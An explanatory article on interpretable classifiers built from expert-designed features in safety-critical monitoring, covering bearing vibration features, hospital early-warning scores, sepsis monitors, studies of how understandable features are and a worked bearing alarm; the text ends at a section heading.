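# Interpretable classifiers built from expert-designed features in safety-critical monitoring

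## What a monitoring classifier does, and the argument for making it interpretable

A monitoring system tracks a machine, a patient or an aircraft and raises an alarm when something seems to be going wrong. It relies on a classifier, a procedure that assigns each new reading to a class such as healthy or faulty. Classifiers range from short tables of points that a nurse can add up on paper to models with so many learned parameters that nobody can trace how an input leads to an output. Where a wrong answer can injure or kill, many engineers, doctors and regulators prefer an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it gets from a few quantities chosen by specialists to its output. Others prefer whichever model catches the most faults in thorough testing, even if nobody can follow it.

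### From signal to alarm

The steps from sensor to response are much the same in every field. For machines, ISO's standard *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2007) sets out six blocks of processing: data acquisition, data manipulation, state detection, health assessment, prognostic assessment and advisory generation. In a vibration monitor on a pump, for example, a sensor on the bearing housing records thousands of acceleration values a second. A single value means very little, so software condenses each stretch of signal into features, which are quantities computed from the raw data and given to the classifier. A common feature is the root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average of the squared values, which measures how hard the machine is shaking overall. The classifier combines the features into a score, and an alarm sounds if the score reaches a set threshold.

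The operator is the person who receives the alarm and decides what to do, such as a maintenance engineer, a nurse or a pilot. exida's *Alarm Management*, a consultancy's guide to the alarm standards of the process industries, requires an alarm to reach an operator, indicate an abnormal condition and call for a timely response. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) divides the operator's part into detecting, diagnosing and responding. Interpretability matters mostly for diagnosis. A buzzer is enough to get an operator's attention, but deciding whether to stop a pump or let it run until the weekend requires some idea of what set the buzzer off.

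*SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a system collects and selects data for one unnamed engine part in a fleet of Scania trucks. On-board sensors feed the vehicle's control units, and company experts picked 14 variables from the available data, eight of them running counters and six histograms. A histogram of this type might record how far a truck has driven in each of four ranges of outside temperature. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes the remaining steps. A gateway on the truck sends the data to a central store, a model estimates how close the part is to failure, and the fleet manager gets an alert.

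Scania's variables are expert-designed features, meaning that a specialist chose or defined each one because of what it indicates about the monitored system. A feature is understandable if the person who must act on it knows what it means and can check it. Expert-designed features do not always meet this standard. Scania published its variables under numbers such as 167 and 835 to protect trade secrets, so outsiders cannot tell what any of them measures.

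### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A classifier can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm when there is none. Engineers choose the threshold for flagging a fault, so they can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

Hospital wards give a clear example. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) assigns points to a patient's vital signs according to how abnormal they are, and adds the points up. Its successor, NEWS2, is in use across NHS England. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, expert opinion shaped that version, which works from vital signs and ignores age, frailty and laboratory results. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the original NEWS for 362,926 stays at seven American hospital campuses. In 16,693 of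 the stays the patient deteriorated, meaning that he or she died on the ward or went from it to intensive care. Their counts give this table for two common thresholds:

| Alarm when NEWS reaches | Deteriorations caught | Misses | False alarms | Rightly silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14,055 | 2,638 | 101,246 | 244,987 |
| 7 | 11,238 | 5,455 | 40,253 | 305,980 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 prevents 60,993 false alarms but misses 2,817 more deteriorations, or about 22 false alarms prevented for each additional miss.

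Whether this is a good bargain depends on what each error costs. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) gives a simple formula for industrial monitors. Let R be the share of real faults that the classifier catches, P the share of its alarms that are true, and κ the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The expected cost per real fault, counted in misses, is then

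C(κ) = κ · R(1 − P)/P + (1 − R).

The fraction R(1 − P)/P is the number of false alarms for every real fault, and 1 − R is the share of faults missed. With the ward figures, the cost is 6.07κ + 0.16 at threshold 5 and 2.41κ + 0.33 at threshold 7. The two are equal when κ is about 0.046, or 1/22, so a hospital that considers a miss worse than 22 false alarms should keep the lower threshold. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* acknowledges that the formula is crude, since real costs also depend on when the first alarm comes and whether repeated alarms for the same fault add anything.

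To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the probability that a model correctly ranks the risk of two randomly chosen cases, one with the outcome and one without. Random ranking scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. NEWS reached 83% on the wards in the table.

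A classifier with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because AUROC does not depend on how rare the fault is. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed one sepsis monitor at four American health systems, with the threshold at each set to catch 60% of cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUROC was 92% and one alert in five was true. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUROC was only 85%, but about one alert in four was true because sepsis occurred in 6.4% of stays, compared with 1.8% at MetroHealth. Catching 60% of cases also required different thresholds at different sites, such as a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory.

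A monitor's measured accuracy also depends on what is counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 86% for the same monitor when each hospital stay counts once, but 62% when every prediction counts separately, with roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. Readers need to know which unit was used to interpret any claim that one model is "more accurate" than another.

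### Model forms, and two ways of being a black box

Six or seven forms of model come up often. A weighted score multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. NEWS is a weighted score with whole-number points. Logistic regression also adds up weighted features, but it learns the weights from data and converts the total into a probability. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches a class. A rule list is an ordered list of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits the case determines the class.

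An additive model's score is the sum of separate contributions from each feature or pair of features, and each contribution can follow a curve. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) fits such a model to vibration data from a dairy plant and plots the curves for its two most important features, both RMS measures, so an engineer can see how the score changes as the vibration grows.

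A random forest trains many decision trees on random portions of the data and outputs the class most of them predict. Boosting trains trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units with learned weights, and can work on the raw signal without expert-designed features.

A classifier's interpretability depends as much on its size as on its form. A person can easily follow a decision tree with five tests, but not one with five thousand. Forests, boosted trees and neural networks are in practice always too big to follow.

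In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the best-known statement of the preference for interpretable models, Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Hospitals use both kinds. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, describe a ward monitor that uses boosted trees with 97 features. They list the features and rank them by importance, but no nurse could work out a score by hand. The deterioration index that Byrd and colleagues tested is a form of logistic regression, which is simple enough to follow, but it belongs to the software company Epic. Wong and colleagues describe the 2018 version of Epic's sepsis monitor as a proprietary logistic regression and the 2022 version as proprietary boosted trees, which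 makes the later version a black box by both criteria.

Secrecy and complexity need separate arguments because they have different remedies. If Epic published the weights of its first sepsis model, anyone could follow it. If Epic published every branch of the second, outsiders could test it, which would be valuable, but they still couldn't follow it.

### What is different about safety-critical monitoring

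Faults are rare. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) notes that in many industrial problems fewer than 1% of examples are faulty. In Scania's test set, 142 of the 5,045 trucks were close to failure, though that rate may not match real fleets, because the company adjusted repair rates before publishing the data. A classifier that labeled every truck in the set healthy would be right 97% of the time but would miss every truck close to failure.

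Labelled faults are fewer still, because someone has to establish what was wrong. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* points out that the tests needed to label data can be too expensive to run, and that artificial defects do not fully replace real ones. Scania had to restrict its data to trucks with a complete service history at its own workshops. This shortage favours models with few parameters and a lot of built-in engineering knowledge, because there is little data to learn from. It also makes it hard to prove by testing that any model works, which is a particular problem for black boxes because testing is the only way to justify them.

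Misses are usually much worse than false alarms. Scania's experts priced an unnecessary workshop check at 7 to 10 units and failing to flag a truck in trouble at 200 to 500. At those prices, treating every test truck as about to fail would cost 49,671 units and treating every truck as healthy would cost 56,100, so a fleet owner with no classifier would do better to inspect every truck than none. The best of three families of boosted-tree models that Dimidov and colleagues trained averaged about 38,800 units, roughly a fifth less than inspecting every truck. But false alarms also do harm, and an alarm that staff ignore is as bad as a miss. Edelson and colleagues warn that hospital staff are likely to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, or that the tool will draw nurses and intensive-care beds away from patients who need them more.

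Finally, a named person answers for the response, such as the decision to ground the helicopter or to leave the patient where she is. *A Review of Machine Learning for Cavitation Intensity Recognition* (2025) reports that maintenance staff find it hard to trust a deep-learning diagnosis that comes with no reasoning about the fault. In *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025) write that features and thresholds set by hand demand a lot of expertise and adapt poorly to varied production data, while machine learning detects faults well but meets limited acceptance as a black box. Acceptance is a weak reason to choose a model, though, because an engineer can be comfortable with a monitor that is wrong.

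### The argument in six premises

So the case for an interpretable classifier with expert-designed features has to claim more than that people like it. Set out in full, it needs six premises:

1. Operators understand the features.
2. Operators can follow the path from the features to the alarm.
3. An interpretable model gives up little accuracy compared with the best black box.
4. Other methods do not supply the same explanation.
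5. People who have the explanation make better decisions.
6. Where errors are grave, this gain outweighs the accuracy and the labour that the interpretable model costs.

An operator needs to understand a classifier's features and also be able to follow how it gets from them to its output. Either is possible without the other. Every nurse knows what a heart rate is, but that doesn't explain how a neural network uses it. A mechanic can easily follow a rule that sounds the alarm when variable 167 exceeds 40, yet still not understand the alarm because he doesn't know what variable 167 measures.

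The fourth premise addresses the objection that one could keep the more accurate black box and add a post hoc explanation, an account of its output that a second method produces after training. Hofmann and colleagues do this for a crimping process. If such explanations were faithful, meaning that they matched what the model computed, and operators could use them as readily as a simpler model, there would be much less reason to accept the simpler model.

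The argument's promised benefits all depend on the claim that interpretability leads to better decisions, but explanations normally come only with alarms. An explanation can help an operator dismiss a false alarm or go straight to the right bearing after a true one. When the classifier misses a fault, it raises no alarm, so the operator gets no explanation. If the simpler model is less accurate because it misses more faults, better handling of alarms cannot recover those faults; it can only offset them with gains elsewhere. Engineers who can read the model may be able to prevent such misses by finding and fixing its blind spots before it goes into service.

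The last premise is a judgement about trade-offs, and it may hold at one installation but not at another. Rudin argues that in high-stakes work analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. The loss of accuracy is harder to judge in general, because it depends on how many more faults go unflagged and how serious each one is. A defender of the black box can accept that operators understand the features and can follow the simple model, but still argue that tests show the black box catches more faults at the site where it will be used. That argument is strong for a hospital ward with thousands of recorded deteriorations, but much weaker for a gearbox that has failed only a handful of times.

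## When a feature is understandable to the person who must act on it

The assumption that operators understand the features is easiest to defend for rolling bearings, because simple geometry links some vibration features to a single damaged part. It is harder to defend in fields such as child welfare and heart surgery, where specialists designed features that confused their users.

### A feature with a physical cause

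A rolling bearing has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring fixed in the housing, and a row of balls between the rings, held apart by a cage. If a small pit forms in the outer ring's track, every ball that rolls over it causes an impact. Brüel & Kjær, a maker of vibration instruments, explains that at constant speed the bearing's geometry alone determines how often these impacts repeat.

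Where a ball touches the outer ring, the surface is stationary. Where it touches the inner ring, the surface moves with the shaft. A ball that rolls without slipping travels at the average of the two speeds, so the balls and cage go round at a little under half the speed of the shaft. Every ball passes the pit once per turn of the cage, and the number of impacts per second is therefore

(N/2) · f · (1 − (d/D) · cos φ).

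Here N is the number of balls, f is the shaft speed in turns per second, d is the diameter of a ball, and D is the pitch diameter, which is the diameter of the circle through the centres of the balls. The contact angle φ is the angle between the line along which a ball presses on the rings and a plane perpendicular to the shaft. In an ordinary ball bearing φ is close to zero, so cos φ is close to 1.

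Many researchers test fault detectors on recordings from a motor at Case Western Reserve University. The university's *Apparatus & Procedures* describes how engineers used electric sparks to cut pits of 7 to 40 thousandths of an inch into the motor's bearings. The bearing at the drive end has nine balls, and the ratio of ball diameter to pitch diameter (d/D) is about 0.203. At 1797 revolutions per minute the shaft turns 29.95 times a second, so a pit in the outer ring produces 4.5 × 29.95 × 0.797, or about 107, impacts a second. Under full load the motor slows to 1720 revolutions per minute and the rate drops to about 103 impacts a second, but there are still about 3.6 impacts per turn of the shaft.

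The ratio of vibration frequency to shaft speed helps engineers diagnose a fault. Sensemore's *bearing fault frequency calculator* points out that an unbalanced shaft vibrates at the shaft speed and a misaligned one at twice the shaft speed, while bearing faults never fall on a whole multiple. An engineer who finds strong vibration at 3.6 times the shaft speed has good reason to suspect the outer ring, and can repeat the calculation with a bearing catalogue and a speed reading. NI's *Calculate Characteristic Frequencies and Orders* cautions that the formula holds only if the balls do not slip. The match is therefore rarely perfect, and engineers look for a peak near the calculated rate.

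### How engineers extract it from the vibration

An ordinary spectrum, which plots the strength of the vibration at each frequency, may show nothing remarkable at 107 Hz. According to an article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine, the impacts set the bearing and its housing vibrating at their own natural frequencies, much as a hammer makes a bell ring. This ringing is often at several thousand hertz. SpectraQuest's *Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearing Faults using Envelope Analysis* adds that the fault signal has very little energy and that noise and other vibrations overwhelm it. Envelope analysis recovers the rate at which the hammer strikes:

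1. Filter the signal to keep only a band of frequencies in which the structure rings.
2. Trace the outline, or envelope, of the ringing. The outline jumps at each impact and then dies away.
3. Compute the spectrum of the outline. A pit in the outer ring of the Case Western bearing now gives a peak near 107 Hz, usually with smaller ones at multiples of it.

In a note for Brüel & Kjær, Courrech and Gaudet trace the outline with the Hilbert transform, which gives the strength of an oscillation at each moment. The feature is the height of the resulting peak.

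Other vibration features describe the signal without referring to any part of the machine. The simplest is RMS, which measures overall vibration. Brüel & Kjær recommends plotting it over time to predict when a bearing will need replacing, though RMS often rises only late in the bearing's life.

Kurtosis measures how much of the signal's variation comes from rare, extreme readings. It is the average fourth power of the readings' distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, which is the average squared distance. Random noise that follows a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Sharp impacts raise it because the fourth power magnifies large distances far more than small ones.

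An invented signal makes the difference plain. Take 1,000 readings, half of them positive and half negative, so that the mean is zero:

| Size of the readings | RMS | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 998 at 1, two at 10 | 1.09 | 14.6 |
| 500 at 1, 500 at 10 | 7.11 | 2.0 |

Two spikes barely change RMS but multiply kurtosis by almost fifteen. When half the readings are spikes, RMS is seven times its original value, but kurtosis has fallen almost to where it started because large readings are no longer rare. A rise in kurtosis can therefore indicate early damage, but kurtosis can fall again as the damage spreads.

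Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, combine RMS, kurtosis and three similar statistics with the envelope peaks at each fault rate and its multiples. A random forest using these features reached an AUROC of 85% on Case Western bearings not seen in training. They consider it a drawback that the envelope peaks require the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions, which a plant may not have on record. Helicopter engineers use similar features, which they call condition indicators.

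### What users made of the features

A vibration analyst knows what all these numbers mean, but users in other fields have often struggled with features that specialists prepared for them. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) draw on their projects in five fields, where they introduced machine learning to people who knew the work but not the software.

One case Zytek and colleagues describe is a tool for social workers who decide whether to investigate a report of possible child abuse. The tool gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20, using a simple weighted sum of more than 400 hand-defined features. Even when the researchers showed the social workers how much each feature had contributed to the score, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features themselves. Some had baffling wording, such as a statement that the child's role as a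 sibling was "FALSE". Others seemed to have nothing to do with abuse, such as whether the family received food aid. One expert saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a risk score, "which I can't imagine is protective".

The expert could raise the objection about birth dates because they knew exactly what the feature meant, and so could see that the model might be relying on an accident of record-keeping. But the pattern might have been real and the expert's expectation wrong, and only data could settle which was the case.

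In cybersecurity, the users were analysts hunting for malware that contacts its controller through long lists of machine-generated web addresses. The classifier used summaries such as the number of failed address lookups and the randomness of the addresses. These summaries could justify an alarm, but the analysts found the raw logs more useful because they then had to investigate the specific addresses a suspect computer had tried to reach.

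Six clinicians with an average of 17.5 years' experience found some features in a model that predicted complications after heart surgery harder to interpret than the original signal. These features condensed a patient's recordings into a single figure, such as an average pulse. An average of 80 could come from a steady pulse or from one that swung between 50 and 110, and a clinician would respond differently to each. Satellite engineers wanted to know which readings were real and which the software had filled in.

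In online education, by contrast, course designers and teachers preferred broad concepts such as "participation", which combined hours of video watched with homework attempts and other records. The social workers also had too many separate figures to absorb, so Zytek and colleagues suggest adding up different types of abuse referral. Raw data are therefore not always clearer than summaries. A teacher judging a whole class can use a broad summary, but a surgeon deciding what to do about one patient's pulse needs to see its shape.

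From these projects the team drew up a list of properties that a feature may have or lack. Six of them matter most to an operator:

| Property | What it requires | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Plain words or familiar codes | "x12" |
| Human-worded | The phrasing a user would choose | "Gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity that users can reason about | The logarithm of humidity |
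| Meaningful | A reason to think it bears on the outcome | Missing birth dates, as a sign of safety |
| Trackable | A link back to the raw data | A summary of network traffic without the logs |
| Simulatable | Enough information to recompute it | "Test grade over time", with no formula |

An operator who has to check an alarm needs to be able to trace a feature to its sensor, as well as understand what real-world quantity it represents. A pilot who sees a strange fuel pressure reading but cannot trace it to a particular gauge cannot tell whether the pump or the sensor is failing.

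The evidence from the five fields comes mostly from the team's experience of building tools, with formal user studies in only some of the projects, and it does not measure how much of the confusion the features caused. The social workers might have had trouble even with perfect wording, because a weighted sum of 400 terms is too long for anyone to follow in full. But the project does show that a simple type of model and hand-made features are not enough to make a tool understandable.

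### Measuring understanding

Researchers have rarely checked whether users understand features. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, drawn from 19 leading conferences and journals. Forty-seven used the term without elaborating, only 30 offered a definition or measure, and one measured interpretability with a user study. That study gave 35 online workers the formula for each feature and asked them to calculate its value on new data. The test is demanding, but a person can pass it by doing the arithmetic correctly without knowing what the result implies.

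Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire to measure how well people understand a feature. Raters mark their agreement, from 1 to 5, with eight statements about a numerical feature or nine about a categorical one. Most concern the feature itself, such as whether the rater knows what it measures and can tell a high value from a low one. The last three concern whether the feature is an important and fair basis for the prediction. The team recruited 1,440 people to rate features from medicine, lending and hiring, and used half of the sample to choose the statements and the other half to confirm that they formed two groups.

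For numerical features, the correlation between the two groups of statements was only about 0.5. Understanding a feature evidently differs from accepting that it belongs in the decision, as the remark about birth dates suggests, so an average over all the statements can hide which of the two is missing. The scale also measures what people believe they understand, so someone who is confidently wrong about kurtosis would give it a high score.

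In a small pilot study, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, had 54 people rate the features in two public datasets. One dataset is used to predict which customers will leave a phone company, and the other to predict from a health check whether a person smokes. Respondents found "Partner" in the phone data and "hearing (left)" in the health data the hardest to understand, although both are everyday words. The team suspects that people did not know how the values were measured or coded, and recommends giving raters a key.

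The ratings can also guide which features go into a model. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in a larger trial with about 30 ratings per feature, reported in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. An algorithm shortlisted the eight or nine features most useful for prediction, and the team kept the five with the highest understandability scores. They trained one random forest on these five and, for comparison, another on the five most useful features regardless of score. In the health data, the understandable set had age and weight where the other had creatinine and GTP, two blood measurements that few laypeople know.

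Choosing the more understandable features barely changed balanced accuracy, the average share of each class that a model gets right. It was 75.3% with the more understandable features and 75.4% with the other short list in the phone data, and 75.5% and 75.4% in the health data. A forest with all 24 health features averaged 83.1%, nearly eight points more than either list of five, although the comparison is rough because the team tuned the settings of the small models but not those of the large one. In the phone data, the forest with all the features did no better than the small models.

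The team then showed members of the public pairs of written explanations, one from each five-feature model, and asked which they understood better. Participants chose the explanation with the more understandable features an estimated 64.5% of the time for the phone data and 71.5% for the health data. When other participants rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, the ratings differed by only 1.03 and 0.08 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. People seem to notice the difference when they see both explanations, but it may be too small to matter to someone who sees only one.

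Neither task tested whether anyone could use an explanation to spot an error, and none of the raters had to respond to an alarm. The choice of raters matters because a monitor for doctors that was built around the public's ratings could discard a measurement doctors understand, such as creatinine.

### Four hard cases

Some features are hard to classify as understandable or not, because combining understandable measurements does not always produce an understandable result. A principal component, for example, is a weighted sum of many measurements, with weights that an algorithm picks to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. Zytek and colleagues give an example from records of forest land, which contain familiar quantities such as elevation and distance to water. The first principal component of one patch is −1.965. Anyone with the weights could recompute that figure, but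 it does not correspond to anything a forester could observe on the ground.

Standardised values are easier to make readable. Standardising subtracts the average from a measurement and divides by the standard deviation, which puts all the features on a common scale. The same patch of forest has an elevation of 3,179 metres, which becomes 0.784. The display can convert this back to metres without changing the model's computation. Natural units also make mistakes easier to catch. One sample explanation in the first trial by Rossberg and colleagues gave a customer's tenure with the phone company as 6487.79, without a unit. The dataset counts tenure in months, so the customer would have joined about 540 years ago, and anyone who saw "months" next to the number would have noticed the mistake.

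A filled-in value can mislead even an expert. Many models cannot run with gaps in their data, so software replaces a missing reading with an estimate, such as the average for all patients. A nurse who sees a potassium level of 4.1 on a monitor knows that it is normal, but she may not know that it is an estimate and that nobody has tested this patient's blood. Marking every value the software supplied, as the satellite engineers wanted, would also show her that a test is due.

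Whether kurtosis is understandable depends on the reader. A vibration analyst who sees it climb from 3 to 14 suspects sharp impacts and checks the envelope spectrum to find their source. If it then falls to 4 while RMS keeps rising, the analyst will suspect that the damage has spread. A layman who has learned only that high kurtosis is bad would conclude from the same fall that the bearing had recovered. He could memorise the formula and still make that mistake, because he doesn't know how bearings fail. The rate of impacts from a damaged outer ring is much easier to explain to him, since he can picture the bearing's nine balls striking a pit.

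### Why "expert-designed" does not mean "understandable"

Writers on machine learning often equate expert-designed features with understandable ones. Of the 30 papers in the review that defined an interpretable feature, seven defined it as one that humans had selected or engineered, or that resembled such a feature. That definition describes where a feature came from, but whether a feature is understandable depends on who is reading it. Experts usually design a feature to separate healthy cases from faulty ones, and a feature can do this very well while meaning nothing to the person on shift. Conversely, an algorithm picked age and weight from the health records in the larger trial, and people can understand both without an expert having designed them.

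Whether operators understand the features has to be established separately for each group. A plant whose alarms go to trained vibration analysts can probably assume that they do. If the alarms go to a general maintenance crew, the plant should show the crew some past alarms and ask what each feature measures, whether its value is unusual and how they would check it. Their answers would reveal more than a questionnaire about how well they think they understand the features.

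When operators fail such a test, engineers can often translate the features without changing the model. For example, they could label the peak at 107 Hz "impacts from the outer ring" and show the spectrum beside it. But Zytek and colleagues warn that a friendlier feature may be less faithful to what the model used, and may even hide it. Their example is a model that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes and raises the scores of Black people. A developer could fold race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors", which would make the explanation easier to read but conceal the model's use of race, which a judge would need to know about.

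## How much of a decision the features can explain

An operator who understands the features must still understand how they led to the alarm. Even a very simple classifier shows her only how the score is calculated from the features, which leaves out many of the reasons it is calculated that way.

### Three meanings of "transparent"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and separated three properties it might refer to:

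- **Simulatability.** A person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability.** Each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning of its own, like a test in a decision tree that reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- **Algorithmic transparency.** People understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it will settle on a single solution.

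A model can have one of these properties without the others. A rule on one of Scania's numbered variables is simulatable but not decomposable. Mathematicians understand how a linear model with a million weights is trained, but that does not help a nurse understand its decisions. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a very large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

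He also objects that a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match a neural network's accuracy, while the network can start from raw measurements that people recognise. The linear model may then gain its accuracy by giving up decomposability. This objection is strong against a feature like the logarithm of humidity, but much weaker against the rate of impacts from a damaged bearing ring.

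*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by the same three properties, and it limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can work through them. An operator needs the first two properties, while the third, algorithmic transparency, matters more to the engineers who will retrain the model on new data.

### A bearing alarm worked by hand

The following alarm is invented, weights included. A monitor computes three features for a bearing and expresses each as a number of standard deviations above the average for healthy bearings. A logistic regression combines them:

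score = −3.5 + 0.3 · kurtosis + 0.9 · fault-frequency amplitude + 0.4 · RMS.

The fault-frequency amplitude is the height of the envelope peak at the rate of impacts from a damaged outer ring. One morning the monitor produces these figures:

| Term | Reading | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −3.50 |
| Kurtosis | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Fault-frequency amplitude | 4.0 | 0.9 | 3.60 |
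| RMS | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| **Score** | | | **0.73** |

The probability of a fault is 1/(1 + e^−score), or about 67%. This is above the 50% alarm threshold, so the alarm sounds. A bearing with average healthy readings would score −3.5, which gives a fault probability of 3%.

The features partly explain this bearing's alarm. Its score is 4.23 points above the healthy average, and the three contributions add up to exactly that difference, 85% of which comes from the fault-frequency amplitude. The explanation is partial because it takes the weights, the choice of features and the threshold as given.

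The operator can also remove a term without affecting the others. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) shows that a given change to one feature in an additive logistic model moves the score by the same amount, regardless of the other features' values.

Suppose she knows that the shaft-speed sensor has been faulty since yesterday. The software multiplies the measured speed by about 3.6 to find the frequency of the outer-ring peak, so a wrong speed makes it check the wrong frequency. If the sensor read 1,797 revolutions per minute, the software checked 107 Hz. If the shaft was really turning at about 1,610, that is four times the shaft speed, and a pump impeller with four vanes could produce a peak there even if the bearing is healthy. Kurtosis and RMS do not use the speed reading. Without the fault-frequency term, the score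 is −2.87 and the probability about 5%, so the alarm depends almost entirely on a term calculated from the faulty sensor's reading.

Removing the term amounts to assuming that the true amplitude is average for a healthy bearing. She does not know that, so she should not conclude that the chance of a damaged bearing is 5%. She can instead measure the speed with a hand-held tachometer, read the peak at the right frequency and put it into the formula. The alarm stands if the corrected amplitude is at least 2.87/0.9, or about 3.2.

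Rudin argues that black boxes make this sort of correction very difficult. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. It does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges must work out for themselves how to combine that with the score, and she suspects that many do not know it is missing. The difference is smaller in the bearing case, because an engineer with access to a black-box monitor could rerun it with the corrected amplitude and get an answer for this bearing. The operator with the formula needs only a calculator, and can also see beforehand which reading is worth correcting.

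The contributions are harder to interpret than they look because they add up on the scale of the score, the logarithm of the odds of a fault. Here 3.6 points raise the probability from 5% to 67%, but on a bearing already at 67%, they would raise it only to 99%. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) showed 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan the weights of two-feature logistic models and asked how the output would change when one feature did. Participants could usually tell whether it would rise or fall. When asked by how much, they answered "don't know" most often and gave the right answer least often. An operator with a labelled display might do better, since nobody had told the participants what kind of model it was, but the participants worked with models for a living.

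Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the curve that turns scores into probabilities with a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%. Participants mostly answered the same questions correctly with this version, and it lowered AUROC by at most about 0.3 points on public lending and bankruptcy data. In the bearing model, each standard deviation of fault-frequency amplitude would then add 17 percentage points, and the alarm would read 64%. But without that term, the display would read 0% where the original model gives 5%. The straight line turns every probability below about 7% into 0%, which is a poor trade-off where a missed fault could wreck a machine. A display that recalculated the probability whenever the operator removed a term would avoid the problem.

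### What the sum leaves out

The following matters limit how much an interpretable model can explain. A black box leaves all of them unexplained too, so they are not a reason to choose one.

The alarm does not show why the fault-frequency amplitude has a weight of 0.9 and kurtosis only 0.3. Training produced those weights because they fitted past bearings best, and other bearings or features would have led to different ones. Lipton gives the example of a flu-risk model, in which vaccination may get a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Both weights can be correct, since each describes what vaccination adds to the other features in its model.

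A feature can have a large weight without any connection to the fault. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes two channels, one recording a signal plus noise and the other recording only the noise. The best model subtracts the second from the first, so the weights are 1 and −1. In a plant, the first channel might be a pump sensor that also picks up vibration from a nearby compressor, and the second a sensor on the compressor. An operator who read the weights as importance would wrongly conclude that the compressor mattered as much as the pump and that its vibration protected the pump. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls such features suppressors and gives a medical example in which a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, yet a model may need age because normal blood pressure depends on it.

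The score does not separate causes from symptoms. A pit in the bearing's outer ring causes the impacts that raise the fault-frequency amplitude, so the amplitude is a symptom, though one with a well-understood mechanism. The features do not include the cause of the pit, perhaps dirty grease or a misaligned shaft, and a crew that replaces the bearing without finding that cause may soon have to replace it again. Acting on a symptom can also change the score without changing the risk. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, which makes them no better able to repay. Similarly, moving the vibration sensor further from the bearing would change the score without repairing the bearing.

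An explanation based on the features also leaves out any information they discarded. At 12,000 readings a second, a common rate for the Case Western recordings, the monitor reduces each second of vibration to three numbers. It has no feature for the inner ring. If a pit there raised kurtosis to 4.0 and left the other two numbers at the healthy average, the probability would be only 9% and no alarm would sound. The screen would show three small contributions, with no indication that the monitor lacks a feature for that fault.

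Finally, the threshold depends on the costs of errors, which are unrelated to vibration. Let κ again be the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If the probability of a fault is p, the expected cost is κ(1 − p) for sounding the alarm and p for staying silent, so the alarm is worth sounding when p exceeds κ/(1 + κ). A 50% threshold therefore treats a needless inspection as just as bad as a missed failure. If a miss is 20 times worse, the threshold should be 4.8%, provided the model's probabilities are accurate.

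That would change the outcome for the operator with the faulty speed sensor. Without the fault-frequency term the probability is 5.4%, so the bearing would still be in alarm. Whether her discovery clears the alarm depends on the threshold someone at the plant chose. Vieira and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each type of fault, so that engineers can make the monitor more sensitive to the dangerous ones. An operator would then need to know each threshold.

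### Two features that move together

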